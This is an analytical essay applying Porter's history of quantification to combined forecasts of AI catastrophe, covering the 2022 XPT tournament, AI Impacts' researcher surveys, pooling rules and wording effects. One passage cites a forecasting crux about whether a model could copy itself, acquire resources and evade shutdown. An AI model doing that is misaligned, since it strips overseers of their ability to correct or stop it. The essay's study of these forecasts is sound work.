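# Porter's critique of quantification and combined forecasts of AI risk

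## Porter on why numbers are trusted and how forecasts are combined

An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one number. In discussions of AI risk, the number is usually a probability, such as a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, or a date, such as the year by which AI will match people at most work. Four well-known sources are the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the forecasting website Metaculus and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) writes that there is little empirical evidence on which to assess catastrophic AI risk, and that experts often give their best guesses instead.

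*Trust in Numbers* (1995, new edition 2020), by the historian Theodore Porter of the University of California, Los Angeles, is one of the standard accounts of why people trust numbers. Porter thinks the pressure to use quantitative methods came mostly from politics and administration. The usual explanation is that governments and social scientists copied these methods because they worked in physics and chemistry. Porter argues that modern democracies rely on numbers because their bureaucracies are weak, a thesis that Wise, Morgan and colleagues call "thoroughly counterintuitive" in *Ted's Numbers*, a volume for his retirement. *Trust in Numbers* is about accountants, actuaries, engineers and scientists, and does not cover AI.

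### Porter's argument

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance". Two neighbours who trade grain can agree on a measure between themselves, but a buyer in another province has to rely on somebody else's bushel. In eighteenth-century Europe, regions kept their own bushels as symbols of liberty, and it took state power to impose a common one. Livingstone (1997), in *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, a review of Porter's book, explains that a uniform standard spares people from having to make judgments on the spot. A stranger can accept the figure without knowing who did the measuring.

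Rules also restrain the person who applies them. Porter's example is income tax. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, or it could appoint expert "accountant-kings" to tell each person what to pay. Porter concedes that the experts might do better than the tax code, but their decisions would differ from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of favouritism. The code is rigid and enormous because nobody is willing to trust either the taxpayer or the official.

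Experts seldom want to work this way. In an interview with Adam Florin for the magazine Triple Canopy, Porter said that professionals left alone would make adjustments and even exceptions where these seemed necessary. They give up that freedom when sceptical outsiders attack them. For this reason, Porter writes, physics did not lead the way in adopting strict rules of statistical inference, which surprises many social scientists. Parapsychology was one of the first fields within psychology to adopt them, because its claims were so suspect that its researchers needed any evidence of objectivity they could find.

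These fields sought what is called mechanical objectivity, which means following explicit rules so that the result does not depend on who applies them. "Objective" here means "impersonal" rather than "true", and much confusion about Porter comes from treating the two as the same.

### The engineers and the actuaries

For a long time, the US Army Corps of Engineers built dams, levees and waterways within a patronage system. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its calculations closely. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before any flood-control project could go ahead. Porter thinks the law changed little by itself and that opposition to the Corps did more. Electric utilities, which regarded public dams as creeping socialism, sent representatives to congressional hearings to complain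 that the Corps had ignored how power use varies over the day. Railroads attacked its estimates of canal freight. The Corps had to explain its sampling, interest rates and traffic forecasts in public. It won most of these disputes, but each one made it harder for the Corps to defend a figure by appealing to its own discretion.

Rivalry between agencies caused worse trouble. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the West, wanted to dam the Kings River in California. A presidential directive set a seemingly neutral test, under which the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control would decide which agency got the project. The rule was clear, but it didn't settle the dispute because each agency was free to choose what went into the calculation, and their methods of counting benefits gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President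 Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau of Reclamation, and the open quarrel lasted more than a decade. The agencies moved towards uniform methods only after that, under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget, and brought in economists to apply them.

The British actuaries faced similar pressure and resisted it. In the mid-nineteenth century, life insurance companies were failing and leaving policyholders unpaid, and a parliamentary committee wanted to know how the government could tell a sound company from a bad one. Experienced actuaries answered that no formula could do this, and that uniform rules of calculation might simply produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, testifying to an earlier committee, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician who had never worked in insurance. Ravetz (1997), in *In Numbers We Trust*, another review of the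 book, notes that the profession also argued, less flatteringly, that too much openness would alarm the public.

The outcome favored the actuaries. Their own journal reprinted *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations* with the remark that its recommendations matched the profession's resolutions about as closely as possible. The Life Assurance Companies Act of 1870 partly reversed this victory by letting outsiders see some of what actuaries found. It required companies to have an actuary investigate their finances at intervals and to send the Board of Trade an abstract in a prescribed form. The Spectator welcomed the first official report on these returns because an ordinary man could at last choose an insurer intelligently.

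American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s, arguing that their work was an art of interpretation and that the public should rely on their professional judgment. They largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Hagendijk, in a 1999 review essay, singles out this contrast as typical of the questions the book raises. Porter's answer is that the accountants were not an elite, by which he means a group that society allows to use discretion in matters of public interest.

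### Mechanical and disciplinary objectivity

The actuaries were defending disciplinary objectivity, in which a finding counts as objective because a trusted community of specialists agrees on it. Outsiders accept that agreement without asking for explicit rules. Porter's last chapter gives high-energy physics as a striking example. According to Ravetz, the leading physicists rely on a finely graded knowledge of one another's reliability, and published technique matters less than a layman would expect.

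Disciplinary objectivity gives little assurance to someone who does not trust the discipline. Mechanical objectivity can look complete even when the rule covers only the last step and judgment has shaped everything before it. Real practice mixes the two. "Rule-following is always a matter of degree," Porter writes, and he thinks the accountants' routine computations conceal many acts of judgment.

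Porter says that modern methods of quantification are not "evil or false", and in the book he grants, at least for the sake of argument, that science can yield true knowledge of the world. He also doesn't think judgment is always better. Talking to Florin, he gave the example of a welfare office where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may favour people close to them without any ill will, and people they see as different will do badly unless a rigid rule protects them.

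The more serious qualification comes from later historians. Introducing a discussion of their books in 2018, John Handel reports that one of them, Dan Bouk, suggested Porter's title was perhaps too good, because it made the authority of numbers seem too easy. William Deringer's history of English finance between 1688 and 1720 describes partisans attacking each other with elaborate calculations that had no settled authority. On this view, numbers are often fragile, and people use them to fight as much as to settle fights. The objection is fair, though it applies more to the popular version of Porter's argument than to his own cases, such as the Kings River dispute, which was fought with rival numbers. But it does mean that a quoted probability is not, by itself, evidence that anyone trusts it.

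### From many forecasts to one number

Applying Porter to forecasts of AI risk is an interpretation that his book does not commit him to. Some recent writers come close to making this connection. Recht (2026), in *The Quantification Trap*, draws on Porter to criticise the habit of handing decisions to computation and statistical summaries, but does not discuss AI risk forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, attack those forecasts as "pseudo-quantification" but do not mention Porter.

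Porter's account seems at first to fit combined forecasts of AI risk because AI forecasters cannot rely on disciplinary objectivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Outsiders therefore have no agreed expert verdict to accept. The obvious substitute for agreement is a procedure that combines the experts' differing judgements into one figure. How mechanical that procedure is depends on five choices that people must make.

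The organisers must first choose a question. "Will AI be dangerous?" is too vague to forecast, so they replace it with an event and a deadline, and write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Extinction is a narrower event than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so a forecast of one cannot be used as a forecast of the other. Berman and Hirschman's (2018) review essay, *The Sociology of Quantification*, treats Porter's book as the field's one universal reference. The first question they list, who decides what to quantify and how, applies directly to the organisers' choice.

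Then they choose participants. Domain experts are picked for their knowledge of a subject such as AI. Superforecasters are picked for their top record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. The label goes back to a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes the tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won partly by gathering its best forecasters into elite teams. Luckbox's *Science with a touch of art has replaced mysticism* gives the formal cut-off as the top 2%. Superforecasters have shown real skill on a stricter test than most pundits ever face, but the questions resolved within a few years at most, so their record doesn't establish whether the skill carries over to forecasts for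 the year 2100.

Organisers next choose an answer format. They can ask for the probability of an event by a fixed year, or for the year by which the event becomes 50% likely. They can take percentages or odds, and offer a menu of ranges or a blank box. Someone with a firm belief would give consistent answers whatever the format, but most people have no firm belief about the probability of extinction. The ESPAI surveys of AI researchers show how much the format can then affect the answers.

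The fourth choice is the pooling rule, the formula that combines the answers, and the fifth is how to score the forecasters. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, and lower scores are better. Nobody can score forecasts of events in 2100 this way in time to pay a prize. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the XPT therefore also asked its participants to predict each other's forecasts, an approach called reciprocal scoring.

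Even prompt scoring works poorly for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is otherwise just as good but never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which is better, and about a hundred million for a logarithmic score. Far fewer are needed if both answer the same questions, but by similar arithmetic the logarithmic score would still require something like a hundred thousand, which is more than any human track record contains.

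### What averaging does

The case for combining forecasts is statistical. Suppose each forecast equals the truth plus a private error and an error that everyone in the group shares. Private errors tend to cancel when forecasts are averaged. If they are independent, averaging divides their typical size by the square root of the number of forecasters, so a hundred people who each miss by about 10 percentage points produce an average that misses by about 1. But if all hundred are also biased upward by 5 points because they read the same books and entered the field for the same reasons, the average has the same 5-point bias, and adding ten thousand similar forecasters would not reduce it.

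Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasts have this problem. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but they deliberately leave out reasons the forecasts might be too low, so their argument is a better reason to doubt the combined forecast than to lower it.

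The pooling rule matters most when people disagree by large factors, as they do about extinction. If five forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the median is the middle answer, 2%. The mean is the sum divided by five, about 12.5%, most of which comes from the 50% answer. For the geometric mean of odds, each probability *p* is first converted into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives roughly 0.001, 0.005, 0.02, 0.11 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.026, which converts back to a probability of about 2.5%.

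The table repeats the calculation after one change to the original panel at a time.

| Panel | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 2% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| A second person who says 10% replaces the 0.1% forecaster | 10% | 6.2% | 14.5% |
| The 50% forecaster says 90% | 2% | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| The 0.1% forecaster says one in a million | 2% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

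People often recommend the median because extreme answers don't pull it up or down, as the bottom two rows show. But replacing one forecaster multiplies the median by five, from 2% to 10%, because no forecast lies between those values. The mean barely changes with that replacement but rises sharply when the most worried forecaster becomes more worried. Of the three, only the geometric mean of odds changes much depending on whether a forecast is one in a thousand or one in a million.

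The arithmetic is mechanical in Porter's sense, since anyone with a calculator will reproduce every figure in the table, but the choice of column and panel is not. On geopolitical questions, the choice of column can be checked against outcomes. *Forecasting Tournaments*, a paper on the IARPA competition, lists fine-tuned aggregation algorithms among the reasons the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd. Extinction forecasts offer no such outcomes, and different aggregation rules give different results on real answers. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, a blog post, quotes a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4% for the same survey question, and reports that some of the published aggregates differ from one another by more than a factor of ten.

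## Who was asked and how they were scored in the 2022 risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the XPT from June to October 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, helped organise it. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody should base policy on its results, call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's posts swap these counts. For example, Hadshar and FRI's write-up of the AI results mentions 80 superforecasters but then reports answers from 88 of them.

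Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, joined teams, argued in writing and revised their answers. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive rationales.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an early plan for tournaments of this kind, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed measuring persuasion by how much an argument improves other people's forecasts. If a rationale moves a reader from 10% to 30% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.49, and the writer gains 0.32. If the event doesn't happen, the reader's score worsens from 0.01 to 0.09, and the writer loses 0.08. The formula penalizes people who are persuasive and wrong, but like the Brier score, it can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

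### Paying people to predict each other

FRI could hope to check forecasts for 2030 and earlier against events. For later years it used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). In the method's original form, organisers split forecasters with good track records into two separate groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median, and award prizes for the closest predictions.

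It isn't obvious why this would produce honest forecasts instead of guesses about what is fashionable. The argument comes from game theory. Suppose each forecaster researches some quantity θ, such as the number of people pandemics will kill this century, and arrives at an estimate *x*. The estimate contains random error, which shrinks with effort, but it is right on average. The forecaster then submits a forecast *f*. Caring about the truth costs them α(*f* − θ)² when they miss it, and the prize costs them π(*f* − *m*)² when they miss the average forecast *m*. The best choice is a weighted average of what they expect θ and *m* to be:

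*f* = (α·E[θ] + π·E[*m*]) / (α + π)

A forecaster's best guess about θ is *x*. Since everyone else also makes unbiased estimates of θ, the forecaster's best guess about *m* is *x* too. Both terms give the same number, so the forecaster does best by submitting an honest estimate.

The weak point is the assumption that estimates are right on average. If every estimate is too high by the same amount *b* and nobody knows it, each forecaster still does best by submitting *x*. The average settles at θ + *b*, and the prizes go to the forecasters closest to that wrong answer. Reciprocal scoring can't detect this shared error, which also remains after averaging.

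Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method can fail. Forecasters could all settle on a lazy answer, since three people who each say "zero" have predicted one another perfectly. To prevent this, they propose including at least one person who will certainly do the work, and making sure the others know it. Also, someone who has read an obscure but important paper gains nothing by using it if the other group hasn't seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the paper, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this only helps if the other group would accept the evidence once they saw it, and in arguments about AI risk people often don't accept the other side's evidence.

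Reciprocal scoring has done well in a short-range test. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, less than four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that a lottery would decide the prizes. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 when paid for accuracy, −0.52 when paid for matching the panel and −0.34 in the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than paying for accuracy. These results are good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions scored −0.87, better than any other group, so people who tried to match superforecasters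 were trying to match answers close to the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters' answers are also close to the truth on questions such as extinction by 2100.

In Porter's terms, awarding the prizes is mechanical, but the target is the opinion of a group the organisers choose. That is closer to disciplinary objectivity, except that FRI had to assemble the discipline itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures "silver-standard" and concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

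XPT participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on these predictions, whereas the commonly quoted medians come from the participants' own forecasts. Participants therefore had no direct financial reason to shift their own forecasts towards the crowd or to make them more accurate.

### What the two groups forecast

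The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from July 2023, gives the medians for all causes combined, and Hadshar gives the medians for AI.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
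| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, top fifth on reciprocal scoring | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The figures for any cause come from experts in several fields, but those for AI come from about 30 AI experts.

The bottom row shows that the people who best understood the other participants were the least worried, which could be a reason to believe the lower numbers. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters won on reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly measure how well they know one another. The 0.24% also comes from only five people.

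For extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about three times the bottom for experts, according to one reader's calculation in the discussion under FRI's announcement. These intervals cover the uncertainty in each group's median, roughly where it might land if FRI drew another sample of similar people. They don't measure how unsure each forecaster was or how far the group might be from the truth. Individual answers varied far more. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and that the 75th-percentile superforecaster gave only 1%.

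### Why months of debate changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones, although FRI paid them to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

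The first of these facts is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, whether or not they are biased. Overestimating what others would say is harder to excuse, because it was a mistake.

Participants gave more mundane explanations in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

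More engagement should have helped if thin engagement was the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

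The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Since each side could summarise the other's case well, FRI counts this as moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement was simply a misunderstanding. FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so their medians are not estimates of what any wider group believes.

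Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and would change their views about 2100. One of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap in expectation. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director gives an example of the difficulty. One question was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect their estimate to change.

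Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

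FRI also found a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group thought a more intelligent species often drives others extinct. The XPT results fit this explanation, since people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Disciplinary objectivity relies on the judgement of peers in much the same way, but within a single discipline, whereas these peers were split into two groups.

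### How FRI found its experts

Two analysts sorted the tournament's applicants by publication record and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled disagreements after a group discussion. This procedure was fairly rule-bound, but it covered only people who had applied.

According to passages of the Forecasting Research Institute's working paper that readers quote in the discussion under its announcement, the sample "drew heavily" on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as a major threat. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also do not represent their fields, according to the paper. The imbalance probably raised the experts' median, but it is unclear by how much, since people may go to meetups because they already worry about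 AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters lean towards high estimates because their community overlaps with effective altruism. Since few superforecasters had attended a meetup, this is a better objection to the experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Selection was stronger in the adversarial collaboration. The worried participants came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

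A later survey drew on an even more committed group, the attendees of a Summit on Existential Security for leading figures in the field. In February 2026, before the summit, they gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The difference from the XPT experts' 6% does not show that estimates rose, because the respondents were different people answering more than three years later, and the question also counted futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely.

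### The first 38 outcomes

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172 in the tournament.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. These are only four outcomes, and they aren't independent, because fast progress in AI would tend to produce all of them.

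Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts had also expected more change than the superforecasters in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

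The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations in overall accuracy, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, a large gain and good evidence that individual errors were cancelling out. But even after months of expert deliberation, the median did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change at all. The choice of questions somewhat favored the formula, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

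FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose views on extinction to trust. But correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and forecasts of long-term risk were close to zero, so the record so far supports neither the 0.38% nor the 3%.

### Whether these numbers should inform policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people burdened by its decisions. Insurers can point to past accidents, and astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk from large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory, so they have only their judgement. In the XPT rationales, Narayanan and Kapoor found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI cooling the planet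 to help its computers run faster. They don't think such guesses can justify, for example, restricting the open release of AI models.

They also doubt that reciprocal scoring can help, because it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people is to start from a number everyone has seen. They expect forecasters in future tournaments to start from the published XPT medians. The XPT may already have had the same problem, since its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

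Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither 0.38% nor 3% can justify a costly policy by itself. Their advice that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters' looks weaker now, given how the two groups did on AI. A government that rejects the numbers and leaves AI alone is also acting on a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't depend on how good the forecasts are. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that forecast has no better track record than the ones they reject.

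Karger makes a more modest case for the numbers in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Politicians who hold hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but they seldom say how big. A published figure gives people something to disagree with, so a reader can say they are more worried than the experts and explain what the experts missed. Karger admits that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities (FRI's own test on the public showed how much the answer format matters), and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number".

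He compares the project to the surveys that have tracked economists' inflation forecasts since the 1960s. The comparison is generous, because economists soon find out whether their forecasts were right. FRI can track how opinion about extinction changes, but it can't tell whether that opinion is becoming more accurate.

Still, Karger's use of the numbers is much less demanding than using them to justify a policy. It doesn't require anyone to accept 3% as the true risk, and it leaves room for other considerations. Superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, 2.13% against 4%, yet when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share. Each number does have to be reported with the question it answers, and even people who know the results well can confuse the questions. In the same interview, Karger recalled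 the tournament's medians for extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, which are the figures for extinction from any cause.

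## How wording changes the answers in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the ESPAI four times since 2016. Unlike the XPT, it has no teams, debate or prizes for accuracy. Each researcher gets an email, spends about 15 minutes answering questions and receives $50. AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups different wordings of the same question, so a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

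The most detailed results come from October 2023 and appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which a journal published in October 2025. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, wrote to about 20,000 people and got 2,778 responses. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which the survey's leader Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, still lists those results as "coming soon".

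### From three answers to one date

Each person who forecast a milestone gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves year by year. If one person's curve gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another's gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither person thinks the chance is even.

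The researchers had good reason not to average the years instead, because some people answered "never", which was recorded as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the plain average of the answers for when automating every occupation becomes 50% likely is about 784,000 years.

Averaging the curves gives a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2116 that it will be possible to automate every occupation.

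The two forecasts were more than 60 years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the questions seem to describe nearly the same event. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do the surgeon's job too. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work that by its nature calls for a human, such as jury service.

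Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The averaged curve for tasks reaches 80% in about 2110, when the curve for occupations is at about 50%. If disruption alone explained that difference, respondents would have to believe there is a nearly 40% chance of a disaster that delays automation for the rest of the century.

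The other difference seems more important. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. The largest group of suggestions was in computing and mathematics. These questions make people think about the hardest cases, and nothing in the task question does. AI Impacts could test this explanation by putting a similar exercise before the task question for a random half of respondents.

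The answer format also matters. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of an AI milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that beat people at every task, answers in the first format put the 50% point 17 years away, while answers in the second put it 34 years away. The raw answers show the same inconsistency. The first group's median estimate was that the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, but the second group's median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 30%.

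The published date of 2047 combines answers to the two question formats about equally. Using only one format would have given about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the format. The calculation comes close to mechanical objectivity, since anyone can redo it from the anonymised answers that AI Impacts released, but the mix of formats was a choice.

Adamczewski recalculated the combined forecast by treating the task and occupation questions as two wordings of the same question, giving them equal weight and taking the median of the curves instead of the mean. The 50% date became 2073. Most of that change comes from including the occupation answers, because switching to the median barely moves the 50% date for either question alone. The median mainly affects the ends of the curve, giving less weight to very early and very late dates. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the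 better rule. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because many people's curves reach 0% or 100%, and one such value can determine the result regardless of the other answers.

He also replaced the fitted curves, some of which fit the answers poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the original curve put it at 99.98%. Replacing the curves made almost no difference to the average.

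When it announced the results, AI Impacts pointed out that the task and occupation questions got very different answers, but few people repeated this. Adamczewski found seven academic works that cited a date from either question, and six gave only the date for tasks. VentureBeat likewise ran a headline about AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years.

### How 5% became the chance of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked about disaster in four ways. Everyone got the first question in the table and one of the other three.

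| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects (e.g. human extinction), assuming machines that beat people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

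The mean answer to the first question was 9%.

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the estimate in the last row should not be higher than the one in the second, but its median is twice as high. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers. The change in wording raised the share of people answering 10% or more from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

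In January 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. None of the four relevant survey questions was about extinction alone. Half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to a category that includes humans surviving but permanently losing power, and the headlines presented this as researchers' shared estimate of the chance that everyone dies. The paper reporting the survey made this mistake easy by placing three of the questions under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

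AI Impacts chose the broader wording to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. In the FAQ, Grace accepts that this makes it unclear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and says that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. The 5% is also not directly comparable with the XPT experts' 3%, which was for extinction alone and only up to 2100.

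The simplification matters more now that the public takes such percentages literally. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a one-in-ten warning about AI to Boeing's head of safety giving passengers the same warning about the company's next generation of aircraft.

### One in 15 million

A 2023 experiment by FRI raised a more basic doubt about these percentages. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

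The first of these is a drop by a factor of 750,000. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is better. That answer would make the end of humanity this century 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning, which is hard to defend. The FRI post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them.

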